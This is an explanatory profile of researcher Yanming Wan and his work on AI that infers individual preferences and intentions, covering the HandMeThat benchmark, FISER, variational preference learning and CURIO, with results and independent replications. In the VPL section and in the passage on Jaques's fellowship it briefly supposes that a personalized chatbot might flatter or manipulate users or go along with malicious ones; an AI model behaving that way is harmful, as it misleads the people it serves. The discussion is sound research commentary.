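# Yanming Wan: career and research on AI that learns what individual people want

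## Who is Yanming Wan, and how did he come to work with Natasha Jaques?

Yanming Wan is a computer science researcher and PhD student at the University of Washington in Seattle. His adviser is Natasha Jaques, an assistant professor who studies how AI systems can learn from people and from one another. Wan works on systems that infer what a particular person means or prefers. His first papers on the subject were about robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, and his later ones are mainly about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On his homepage, Wan says his main interest is building models that can "better understand human intentions and take actions in the real world".

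### Education and first research

Wan won a gold medal at the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad in November 2018, which guaranteed him university admission. From August 2019 to June 2023 he studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in the Yao Class, a small and highly selective undergraduate computer science programme that the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao founded in 2005. His most recent résumé lists two awards: the Jiang Nanxiang Scholarship in December 2021, which he was the only member of the Yao Class to receive, and a recognition prize of the Yao Award in September 2022.

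Wan's first research was in image processing and had little to do with people's intentions. Between December 2020 and October 2021 he worked in Kaisheng Ma's lab at Tsinghua on low-level vision, which repairs images without interpreting what they show. His project was on data augmentation, which expands a set of training images by flipping, cropping or otherwise altering them. In an older résumé, Wan reports that the usual alterations stopped helping on tasks such as removing noise. He and a PhD student worked on a replacement that guides the model toward the image frequencies the task requires, from low ones for broad shading to high ones for fine texture. He lists no paper from the project and omits the lab from his newer résumé.

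Wan changed subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he spent February to July 2022 as a visiting undergraduate in the CoCoSci (computational cognitive science) Lab. He and his advisers, Jiayuan Mao and Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computer models of human reasoning, produced HandMeThat, a test of whether a machine can follow an ambiguous instruction by considering what the speaker has been doing. Wan says he contributed to the project from the first ideas through the coding and experiments to the writing, and he and Mao are credited equally as first authors. Mao continued to work with Wan, and both Mao and Jaques are co-authors of his 2025 paper on instructions.

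### Natasha Jaques and the Social Reinforcement Learning lab

Wan began his PhD at the university's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering in September 2023. Jaques had not yet arrived and was still a senior research scientist at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Her Social Reinforcement Learning lab opened in January 2024, but Wan nonetheless dates his work in her group from September 2023 in his résumé.

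Before her move, Jaques announced the January start on her website and invited prospective PhD students to apply to the lab, so she was recruiting while Wan was choosing where to go. Neither seems to have said publicly whether he applied to work with her in particular or joined her after the school admitted him. Their time at MIT did not overlap, since she finished her doctorate there in 2019. Their research interests did match, since the lab's research areas include modelling other agents' goals and preferences, which Wan had already worked on in HandMeThat.

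Jaques took her first degrees in computer science and psychology at the University of Regina in Canada, according to *Natasha Jaques*, a University of Washington faculty profile from the time of her appointment. At MIT she worked in Rosalind Picard's group on machine learning and affective computing, which deals with machines that recognise or respond to emotion. From 2020 to 2022 she combined her Google post with a visiting postdoctoral position at the University of California, Berkeley. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences gave her a fellowship in 2025. According to its profile of her, also titled *Natasha Jaques*, she developed foundational techniques for training language models on human feedback during her PhD. The fellowship supports a project on AI that adapts to each user's needs while changing the user's own behaviour as little as possible. This limit on changing behaviour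 is relevant to Wan's subject because a system with a detailed model of a person can manipulate that person more easily.

"Social" in the lab's name refers to learning from others. People and animals learn much of what they can do by watching, imitating and cooperating, and the lab studies whether AI systems can benefit from the same kind of information. Wan's co-authors include Sriyash Poddar and Mickel Liu, who are PhD students in the lab, and Marwa Abdulhai, a PhD student at Berkeley who is an outside collaborator.

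### The ideas behind the research

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that puts away the dishes in somebody's kitchen. The robot picks up a clean glass, tries a shelf and receives a reward. Over many attempts, training strengthens the choices that led to high rewards. The result is a policy, the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each situation. When it is holding a glass, it might choose the upper shelf. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the next reply.

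People can look at two kitchen arrangements and say which they like better, even though nobody can write a formula for a well-arranged kitchen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from such choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to language models, describes the process for a system that summarized Reddit posts. Human evaluators compared pairs of summaries and picked the better one. The researchers then fitted a reward model to those choices, a second model that scores an output by predicting how much people would like it. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy to write summaries with high scores. They could then collect comparisons of the new summaries and repeat the process.

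A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, usually connects choices with scores. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two outputs, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Researchers fit the reward model by adjusting it until these chances agree as well as possible with the choices people actually made.

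The formula accounts for a person being unsure which option they prefer, but not for preferences that differ between people. Suppose ten households compare two kitchens. Seven always want the glasses on the upper shelf, and three always want them on the lower one, perhaps because somebody there cannot reach any higher. A single reward model for all ten will score the upper shelf about 0.85 points higher, which reproduces the 70% of choices in its favour. The gap would be the same if every household were unsure and chose the upper shelf seven times in ten. A policy that maximises this reward puts the glasses on the upper shelf in every kitchen, so three households get the wrong shelf every time. If the households split evenly, the two shelves score the same and the reward gives the robot no basis for choosing between them in any kitchen. Poddar and colleagues describe the same failure in language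 models when some users want detailed answers and others want short ones.

In AI research, alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. Pluralistic alignment means making them serve people whose values and preferences differ, instead of one average person. Some researchers look for a fair way to combine conflicting preferences, drawing on social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions. Poddar and colleagues instead aim for a model that infers what kind of user it is dealing with and then serves that user. Wan's later papers take the same approach. It is easy to defend for choices such as where a household keeps its dishes, which don't affect the neighbours, but it helps less when everyone has to live with the same answer.

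### Google DeepMind and his present post

From September 2024 to March 2025, Wan was a student researcher in Seattle at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. His host was Jiaxing Wu, who also works on personalization. In *RLPF*, Wu, Ning and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to write summaries of a user's past activity that help predict what the user will do next.

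Wan and Wu's joint project became CURIO, a method that rewards a chatbot during a conversation for improving its estimate of what kind of user it is talking to. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu et al., 2025) lists the two as equal contributors and notes that Wan did the work during the internship. When CURIO won a prize at the Allen School's research showcase that autumn, GeekWire's *Inside the UW Allen School* called Wan the lead researcher, which leaves out Wu's equal contribution.

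Jaques also belongs to both institutions. In spring 2026 she introduced herself on a University of Washington course page as an assistant professor and a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, and the CURIO paper already lists both affiliations. Such arrangements are common at the school. GeekWire, whose AI coverage the university underwrites, counted eighteen faculty members who formally divide their time between the school and outside organisations such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Shwetak Patel, a professor who also works at Google, said that these ties give students access to data and computing power that a university lacks, but acknowledged that they also leave professors overcommitted. Research like Wan's benefits considerably, because training a chatbot over whole conversations takes a lot of computing power.

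Wan's homepage still lists him as a second-year student, which he was in the 2024–25 academic year. The Allen School (2025) described him as one of its PhD students in November 2025, and the Social Reinforcement Learning lab listed him among its doctoral students that December. The latest dated evidence is the 5 February 2026 version of *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which gives his affiliation as the University of Washington. If he is still enrolled, he entered his fourth year in autumn 2026.

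### Papers

ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, lists seven items under *Wan, Yanming*, but two are workshop versions of papers that appeared again at larger conferences. It omits *Toward a More Complete OMR Solution* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Wan includes on his homepage. That makes six separate papers between 2022 and early 2026. NeurIPS, AAAI and ICLR are large annual conferences on AI and machine learning, and ISMIR is the conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval.

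| Year | Title | Venue | Wan's place in the author list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *HandMeThat: Human-Robot Communication in Physical and Social Environments* | Track for datasets and benchmarks at NeurIPS | First of three, equal with Jiayuan Mao |
| 2024 | *Toward a More Complete OMR Solution* | ISMIR | Fourth of five |
| 2024 | *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* | NeurIPS | Second of five, equal with Sriyash Poddar |
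| 2025 | *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* | AAAI | First of five |
| 2025 | *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* | NeurIPS | First of five, equal with Jiaxing Wu |
| 2026 | *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | ICLR | Second of six |

In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior adviser. Jaques is the last author on four of the six papers. The exceptions are HandMeThat, which predates Wan's PhD, and the ISMIR paper, whose last author is Noah A. Smith, another researcher at the Allen School.

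The ISMIR paper also differs from the others in subject. It concerns optical music recognition (OMR), the conversion of written scores into a digital form that a computer can play or edit. One common approach first detects the symbols on the page and then works out which of them belong together, such as a note head and its stem. Earlier researchers had mostly trained the second stage on perfect lists of symbols, which no real detector produces. Yang and colleagues trained it on their detector's actual output, including mistakes, and gave it the probability the detector assigned to each possible label for a symbol. On handwritten scores with all 163 symbol classes included, the two changes raised the performance of the whole process by 3.13 percentage points, to 87.10, on a measure the team devised because existing ones did not properly account for errors from both stages.

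## How has he tried to make machines understand ambiguous instructions?

A woman is tidying a cluttered room. She takes a document out of the cabinet, carries it to the sofa, opens a box there and puts the document inside. Then she says to a household robot, "Please give me the dusty one." The room contains more than thirty dusty things, including chairs, kettles, a sock and a Christmas tree, and she could mean any of them. Her actions narrow the choice. She is probably packing away all the documents, and only one of the two still outside the box is dusty.

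People constantly leave out what they expect the listener to know, and they save effort where a short phrase will do. Most earlier research on robots that follow instructions used instructions that spelled out what the speaker wanted. HandMeThat, the benchmark, or standard test, that Wan built at MIT with Mao and Tenenbaum, consists of scenes like the one above. Tenenbaum had worked on reading intentions since at least 2007, when he and two colleagues described it as planning in reverse, in which the observer assumes that a person acts efficiently and asks which goal would make her actions a sensible plan. HandMeThat gives the observer an incomplete instruction as well as the person's actions.

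### How HandMeThat works

A simulator produces each episode in *HandMeThat*, so no real person speaks. It starts with a room of about 230 objects and draws a goal, such as boxing up books or loading the dishwasher, from a list of templates. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum (2023) adapted 69 of the templates from BEHAVIOR-100, an earlier collection of household tasks that people had described. A planning algorithm then finds a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, about 25 on average, and the simulator cuts it off partway. The robot sees only the actions before the cut, typically around fifteen.

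The simulated woman now has to choose what to ask for. The program gives each possible request $m$ a probability:

$$P(m) \propto e^{3U(m) - 1.5c(m)}$$

$U(m)$ is the number of actions the request would save her on average, and $c(m)$ measures how much detail it contains. Each action saved makes a request about 20 times as likely, while each extra detail makes it about 4.5 times less likely.

Her wording comes from the Rational Speech Acts model, a mathematical account of conversation in which speakers choose words by predicting how a sensible listener will take them. The probability that she uses the phrase $u$ to express the request $m$ is

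$$P(u \mid m) \propto L(m \mid u)^2 \, e^{-2c(u)}$$

where $L(m \mid u)$ is the chance that the listener works out $m$ from $u$, and $c(u)$ is the cost of the phrase. "Dusty" costs 1 and an exact type of object, such as "document", costs 3. If the listener would find the right object either way, she is about 400 times as likely to say "the dusty one" as "the dusty document". The calculation assumes a listener who already knows her goal, which the robot does not. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum acknowledge that this makes some episodes impossible to solve, but a realistic listener would have required too much computation.

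The robot receives everything as text: the woman's past actions, her instruction, and a description of the room. In the easier setting the description covers every object, and in the harder one it covers only what the robot can see from where it stands. There are four levels of ambiguity:

- **Level 1:** The words alone settle which objects will do.
- **Level 2:** The robot must also infer the woman's goal, which is enough to find the dusty document.
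- **Level 3:** The robot must also consider why she chose those words. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a room with books everywhere and a single coat, which is on the sofa. If she could use either and asks for "that from the sofa", she probably means a book, since she could have asked for the only coat without saying where it was.
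- **Level 4:** Several candidates remain even after perfect reasoning. Any fruit would complete the picnic, but she happens to want an apple.

A robot earns 100 points for fulfilling the request, loses a point for each action and fails after 40 actions. The researchers also report its success rate, which is easier to compare.

The first version of the dataset has 10,000 episodes, 2,500 at each level. It offered few examples of each goal, and some of its instructions were too ambiguous for anyone to resolve. For example, a woman who had packed only fruit for a picnic might want a drink next, with nothing to indicate whether she meant milk or juice. The second version has 116,146 episodes, about two thirds of them at Level 2. It keeps only 25 of the goal templates, all of which involve moving objects without cleaning, slicing or heating them. The simulated woman also stops at points where her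 earlier actions make her next request easier to predict.

### Why reinforcement learning failed

The reinforcement learning method that Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum tested, the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), came from research on text adventure games. It estimates how valuable each available action is. It succeeded in at most 0.1% of episodes at any level of the first version and 0.0% at every level of the second.

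DRRN failed just as badly at Level 1, where the instructions are unambiguous, so ambiguity cannot be the main cause. The robot has 15 to 30 possible actions at each step and receives a reward only when it completes the task. Even with 15 actions, there are more than 50,000 possible sequences of four, so a robot that begins by acting at random almost never earns a reward it can learn from. When the researchers added rewards for copying an expert's actions in order, the robot often got the first or second action right but still never finished. Another variant learned from recordings of successful episodes and came to overvalue the actions that ended them, so it put objects down as soon as it picked them up.

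A model that imitated expert demonstrations did better. Given a description of the whole room, it succeeded in 28.8% of Level 2 episodes in the second version. When the researchers also gave it a formal statement of what the woman wanted, its success rate rose to 67.2%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out the request, and Wan's next paper on the subject made that a separate step.

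### Inferring the intention first

Wan wrote the follow-up, his 2025 AAAI paper, with Yue Wu, Yiping Wang, Mao and Jaques. Their method is called Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning, or FISER. In the case of the dusty document, it works like this:

1. The model takes in the state of the room, the woman's actions and her sentence.
2. In an optional step called plan recognition, it predicts which part of her overall goal she wants help with. It expresses this in a fixed form: for all documents, inside a box.
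3. It predicts the robot's specific task, which is to get document 2 into her hands. This replaces her ambiguous sentence.
4. It plans the actions: go to the sofa, pick up document 2, go to the woman and give it to her.

The researchers call the second and third steps social reasoning and the fourth embodied reasoning. They built the method from small Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and trained them from scratch. In the best version, one network learns to identify the task and another learns to carry it out. The researchers trained the second network on the correct tasks but tested it using the first network's predictions. For comparison, they trained an end-to-end Transformer, which predicts the robot's actions directly from the input.

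They also tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023, with four increasingly helpful prompts. The first contained only the scene and the rules. The second added practical advice, a list of the 25 goals and the dusty document as a solved example. The third, the FISER prompt, instructed the model to identify the object the woman wanted before planning, and the fourth also asked for her goal. Every system got one attempt of four or five steps, because a robot with 40 actions could keep fetching objects until one was right.

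The table gives success rates on the second version of HandMeThat, with the whole room described.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 100% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Hand-written rule | 100% | 64% | 39% | 29% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 72% | 16% | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, advice, goals and example | 82% | 25% | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, FISER prompt | 80% | 36% | 18% | 17% |
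| GPT-4 Turbo, FISER prompt with plan recognition | 77% | 34% | 17% | 20% |
| End-to-end Transformer | 77.7% | 55.3% | 36.3% | 38.3% |
| Transformer with FISER | 89.0% | 74.0% | 52.3% | 42.7% |
| Transformer with FISER and plan recognition | 72.0% | 74.0% | 52.3% | 51.0% |

The Transformer with FISER succeeded 64.5% of the time on average across the four levels, compared with about 52% for the end-to-end model and 38% for GPT-4 Turbo with the FISER prompt. Wan and colleagues describe the increase from 38% to 64.5% as a 70% improvement over prompting, which is a relative increase.

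Predicting the task first clearly helped. Even a single network that made this prediction partway through reached 73.7% success at Level 2, close to the 74.0% of two separate networks. Training the networks separately made a bigger difference at Level 1, where it raised success from 74.3% to 89.0%. Plan recognition helped at Level 4 but lowered success by 17 points at Level 1, where the robot doesn't need to know the woman's larger purpose.

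### How far the result holds

The simulator has access to the woman's goal, and it supplied the correct answers for the intermediate steps during training. This is only a mild advantage for the robot's task, since the expert demonstrations already show which object to fetch. The plan labels are harder to get because no demonstration includes the statement that all documents belong in the box. In a real home, somebody would have to write such labels by hand.

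The goals also come from the same 25 templates in training and testing, so the model never has to recognise an unfamiliar one. A system can also nearly match the human volunteers at Levels 3 and 4 without inferring any goal. The hand-written rule in the table does so by picking an object of the same kind as those the woman has just handled, although it has direct access to the simulator's records, which the other systems lack. On the first version, the rule scored only 28% at Level 2. That version included tasks such as bottling fruit, in which a woman who has just put fruit on the counter asks for "that one on the table" and means a knife. The second version dropped these tasks, and with them many of the cases where knowing the goal matters most.

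FISER did better than people at Levels 3 and 4, but this result calls for caution. Nobody can deduce which fruit the woman prefers at Level 4, so a model that outperforms people there has probably learned patterns in the simulator from its more than 100,000 training episodes. Its success rate fell to 63.0% at Level 2 and 28.3% at Level 3 on a selection of first-version episodes with familiar goals, which also suggests this, although the unsolvable episodes may account for part of the drop. FISER still beat the previous best method, presented in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration Through Logic-Guided Reasoning* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which infers goals using learned logical rules and scored between 21% and 28%. The comparison is loose because the two methods did not run on an identical set of episodes.

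GPT-4 Turbo had none of this training, so its scores are weak evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that pretrained language models lack the necessary social and embodied reasoning. In one case it fetched a radish for somebody making soup, which is a reasonable guess in a real kitchen but was wrong because the simulator's goals do not connect radishes with soup. It also made less excusable mistakes, such as going to places where the object was not, or handing the woman something she had just put away. Even when the researchers removed every irrelevant object from the room, it succeeded less than 85% of the time.

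GPT-4 Turbo is now long out of date. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) tried the FISER prompt on GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, which scored 81.3%, 18.0%, 8.0% and 7.3% on the four levels. Their own method, CEMIR, adds a generated description and picture of each action the woman has taken, but it made no statistically significant difference for any of the four models they tried.

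GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo, but on a different test. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues used 400 episodes spread evenly over the 25 goals, whereas the full dataset has many Level 2 episodes with easy goals. They also accepted only the exact object the simulator had chosen, even if another would have satisfied the request. Still, the results suggest that ambiguity remained hard for GPT-5 in this setting. There seem to be no published scores for the models that have since replaced it.

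Language models have done much better on other tests of the same ability. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) built a task in which a system has to interpret a partner's incomplete instructions. When given a few examples of how to reason through the task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as 52 human participants.

Like FISER, *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), which Tenenbaum co-authored, supports inferring goals explicitly. Its method estimates the probability of each possible goal by considering how well that goal explains the person's actions and using a language model to estimate how likely she would be to say those words if she had it. The method identified goals far more accurately than GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images,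 and its conclusions correlated strongly with human judgments.

At Level 4, it makes sense for a robot to ask. HandMeThat can answer questions such as "Which color do you like?", and its designers suggested penalizing the robot for each one so that it would not ask about everything. They left the feature out of their experiments because the learning models they tested could not ask questions. FISER cannot ask questions either, and has to act on a single instruction.

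## How does variational preference learning handle users who want different things?

Wan worked on variational preference learning (VPL) in the same period as FISER. Unlike FISER, VPL starts by showing a new user a few pairs of outputs, such as two answers from a chatbot, and recording which one the person prefers in each pair. It uses those choices to infer what kind of user this is and adjusts its rewards to match.

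Sriyash Poddar, joint first author with Wan on the 2024 paper, works on learning from human feedback. Hamish Ivison studies training language models to follow instructions. Abhishek Gupta, a robotics professor at the Allen School, shares the senior role with Jaques. NeurIPS chose the paper for a spotlight presentation, which the Social Reinforcement Learning lab says went to the top 2%. A workshop on pluralistic alignment also nominated it for a best paper award.

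### From a few choices to a personal reward

Opposite preferences cancel out in a chatbot's reward model just as they do with the kitchen shelves. If half of the users score a detailed answer A two points above a short answer B and the other half score it two points below, the first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second group 12%. Overall, users choose A 50% of the time, however many choices the researchers collect.

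Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a partial remedy in 2023, distributional preference learning (DPL). It predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single score, and a wide range suggests that people disagree. But it cannot identify which answer a particular user would prefer, so a chatbot trained with it still couldn't choose answers to suit that user.

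VPL gives the reward model a second input, a list of numbers $z$ that serves as a code for the user. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A,z) - r(B,z))}}$$

With one code the reward model can now put A two points ahead, and with another it can put A two points behind. Nobody tells the system what the numbers in the code mean or how many types of user there are. It learns both from the choices, in four steps:

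1. The program takes several choices that the same person made.
2. A neural network called the encoder turns them into a probability distribution over codes. Ideally the distribution is wide when the choices reveal little about the person and narrow when they reveal a lot.
3. The program draws a code from this distribution and gives it to the reward model together with an output $s$. The reward model returns the score $r(s,z)$.
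4. The program compares the choices these scores predict with the ones the person made, and adjusts both networks.

Training maximises this quantity, averaged over users:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D)}\big[\log P(y \mid A, B, z)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of choices given to the encoder, $q(z \mid D)$ is the encoder's output distribution, and $y$ is the person's actual choice between A and B. The first term is high when the model predicts the choices well. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from $p(z)$, a starting distribution shared by all users. The penalty keeps the codes close together, so a new user's code is likely to fall in a region the reward model was trained on.

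The only information the method needs beyond what ordinary RLHF uses is which choices came from the same person. It doesn't need anyone's age, nationality or stated opinions.

In their experiments with language models, Poddar and colleagues first used a pretrained model to convert each question and answer into a list of numbers, because the full text of every example would have made the encoder's input very long. The user code had 512 numbers with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and 1,024 with Meta's Llama 2. They also repeated each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the user's other choices, and found that the encoder needed this repetition on larger datasets.

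### From rewards to behaviour

The policy also needs the code to act differently for different people. During training, the program draws codes at random from the starting distribution and, for each one, uses the reward model to score recorded robot behaviour as an imaginary user with that code would. The policy learns which actions earn high rewards under each code. When a real user arrives, the encoder infers a code from the person's answers, and the policy uses it without further training.

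Variational preference learning can give different users rewards on different scales, because a choice shows only which of two outputs a person prefers. Rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0, and once the gap between the two rewards is large, widening it hardly changes the predicted choice. The learned rewards might therefore range from 0 to 5 for one user and from 0 to 500 for another whose preferences are no stronger. A policy trained on both users would then mostly learn to satisfy the second.

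Probabilities don't have this problem, because they lie between 0 and 1 for everyone. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced the raw reward of a situation $s$ with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other situations $s'$ from the recorded data:

$$\tilde{r}(s,z) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[P(s \succ s' \mid z)\big]$$

The researchers used 1,000 situations for comparison. In a maze task, this method worked better than dividing the rewards by their maximum, and much better than dividing each user's rewards by that user's average, which made the policy fail.

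The encoder can also help choose the questions. If everyone prefers the same output, asking about it reveals nothing about the user. The program samples many possible sets of two to eight questions and runs the encoder on every pattern of answers a user could give (256 patterns for eight questions). It then picks the set whose answers would reveal the most about the code. It needs to do this only once, because every new user can receive the same questions. In a simulated robot task, the policy did as well with these questions as with twice as many random ones. The researchers suggested the same approach for chatbots but did not test it there.

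### Tests with simulated robots

Simulated users supplied the preferences in all four robot tasks. In the first, a point moved through a maze to the goal its user preferred. In the second, a robot arm put a box in one of two places on a table. The other two took place in a virtual home, where a mobile robot put a bowl in one of five locations in one task and sorted kitchen objects by material or function in the other.

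VPL had the highest success rate in every task. In the maze, it came close to a system that had been given each user's goal, while the policy trained on a standard reward model headed for the wrong place. Most users in the bowl task ranked the desk first, and the standard model learned to rank it first for everyone. VPL still did best when the researchers expanded the maze to ten goals and the bowl task to 100 users.

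In the virtual home tasks, the robot already knew how to move and carry things, so it only had to pick the location with the highest reward. The tasks test whether VPL can identify a user's preference, but not whether a robot can learn a long series of actions from that preference.

### Tests with language models

The first language test was deliberately easy. GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four pets, and two types of simulated user chose between the sentences. Both types liked birds best and rabbits least, but one preferred dogs to cats and the other preferred cats to dogs.

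The harder test used UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. Each simulated user cared about only one of these qualities. In one version, users cared about either helpfulness or honesty, and another version had all four types of user. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

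| Test | Standard model | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons (GPT-2) | 94.92 | 95.00 | 100 |
| Pets, only cats against dogs (GPT-2) | 63.27 | 70.62 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two types (GPT-2) | 49.84 | 49.57 | 74.75 |
| UltraFeedback, four types (GPT-2) | 53.48 | 52.92 | 61.49 |
| UltraFeedback, two types (Llama 2) | 47.17 | 49.51 | 76.41 |

The Llama 2 figures come from a single training run, and the others are averages of three.

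With two types of user, the standard model scored 25 points below VPL, but it could not have done better on this data. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair of answers on which the two types agreed or either had no preference, which left about 4,000 of the original 64,000 pairs. Each remaining pair appears with both labels, so a model with no information about the user will score about 50%. VPL's advantage would be smaller on ordinary data, where people often agree. When all the choices came from one type of user, VPL scored 77.16% and the standard model 77.04%, so VPL's extra components did not reduce its accuracy.

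The task was also easier because the simulated users answered questions from a fixed survey, which contained 100 questions for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. Each user answered up to eight. Because the two types disagreed on every question, a single answer was enough to tell them apart. An encoder could succeed by memorising which answer goes with which type, without learning to recognise honesty or helpfulness in an unfamiliar question. This is harder with four types, since some of them give the same answers, and the advantage shrank to 8 points in that case.

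VPL still beat the other methods when the researchers reversed a quarter of the users' survey answers, and longer surveys made it more robust. This is encouraging for users who sometimes click the wrong button, but real people are inconsistent in less random ways. The test was also relatively easy, because eight answers can identify which of two types a user belongs to fairly reliably even when two of them are wrong.

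Poddar and colleagues acknowledge the synthetic users and the fixed survey as limitations, and explain that large collections of realistic preferences from diverse users did not yet exist. In the language tests, they did not go on to train a chatbot on the personal rewards, so the paper doesn't show whether such a chatbot's answers would suit people better. They warn that it might flatter its users or go along with malicious ones, and suggest that designers could exclude certain topics from personalization.

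### Independent tests

Four other teams have since compared VPL with a standard reward model and with a new method of their own. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used choices by real people. Several members of that team are also at the University of Washington, but not in Jaques's lab. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) and *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) returned to UltraFeedback with newer language models. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) tested VPL on simulated robots and driving. The table again gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

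| Team | Test | Standard model | VPL | Team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Chatbot answers, new users | 61.0 | 58.2 | 71.0 |
| Bose and colleagues | Reddit summaries, new users | 60.0 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Kim and Kim | UltraFeedback, two types | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| Kim and Kim | UltraFeedback, four types | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | UltraFeedback, two types | 49.9 | 50.2 | 75.4 |
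| Wang and colleagues | UltraFeedback, four types | 58.4 | 57.7 | 64.0 |
| Kalra and colleagues | Robot arm with four goals | 54.7 | 52.0 | 93.0 |

In most of these tests VPL did no better than a model that treats everyone alike. The most damaging result comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran the original code. Their standard model scored 50%, which indicates that their two types of user disagreed as evenly as in the 2024 paper. VPL also performed at chance, but their own method reached 75%, so the users' choices contained information that VPL failed to use. They suspect that compressing a person's choices into one code loses too much detail. They used different language models from the original ones, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, but the larger, Llama 3.2 1B, is hardly a weaker starting point than GPT-2.

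Kim and Kim trace the problem to posterior collapse, a well-known failure of models that learn such codes. The reward model receives the complete question and answer, and can predict many choices from those alone. If the code is hard to learn, the reward model gradually stops using it, and the encoder can then avoid the penalty by producing the same distribution for every user. To check for this, Kim and Kim reversed all of a user's choices, which should produce a very different code. In the collapsed models, the code barely changed. Their method creates such an opposite user for every real one and trains the encoder to give the two users mirrored codes.

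Collapse explains only part of the poor results. With four types of user, the code was inactive at every penalty weight Kim and Kim tried. With two types and the weight used in their main comparison, about 88% of the numbers in the code varied from user to user, but accuracy did not improve. Their data also left less room for improvement. It had more than 55,000 training examples, and it must have included many pairs on which the users agreed, because the standard model scored 62%. Even their own method gained only a percentage point on this data.

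The penalty may account for some of the difference from the original results. Poddar and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero for UltraFeedback, which switches the penalty off, whereas Kim and Kim used small positive values. Switching it off would remove one cause of collapse, but also the part of the method meant to keep the codes orderly and their uncertainty meaningful.

The LoRe study tested VPL on real people's preferences. Its chatbot data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations with participants from 75 countries, and included only about four training examples per person. VPL scored 64.6% for people who had appeared in training, slightly above the standard model's 64.0%, but it scored below the standard model for new people. On Reddit summaries, VPL had 50 examples from each new person. It beat the standard model when the 20 people in training had supplied 100 choices each, but lost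 by 64.3% to 62.7% when they had supplied 150 each. Giving VPL more examples from a new user made little difference because the inferred code hardly changed.

LoRe learns a small set of reward functions that all users share and describes each person by the weights given to those functions. For a new user, it has to fit only the weights. This is simpler than VPL's encoder, and it worked better in these tests, including for people who weren't in its training data.

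Kalra and colleagues asked their simulated users to compare whole sequences of actions, whereas users in the original experiments compared single situations. In all six of their environments, VPL predicted choices about as well as the standard model or slightly worse. Its policies sometimes did better than this suggests. On the robot arm, they earned an average reward of 20.4, compared with 16.7 for the standard model and 31.7 for the team's own method. VPL took about five hours to train a reward model for a simulated humanoid, while the team's method took seven seconds. The team also criticises VPL for requiring a fixed number of answers from each user, but this applies to the simple encoder for robots, and the language version accepted two to eight answers.

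All four teams were presenting a competitor to VPL, so they had less reason to make VPL perform well than their own method, although Wang and colleagues say they tuned every method as its creators advised. Some comparisons are also uneven. *PerSPL* (2026) runs VPL on its original GPT-2, while most competing methods use features from a much newer reward model, so a low score there may be due more to the old language model than to VPL itself.

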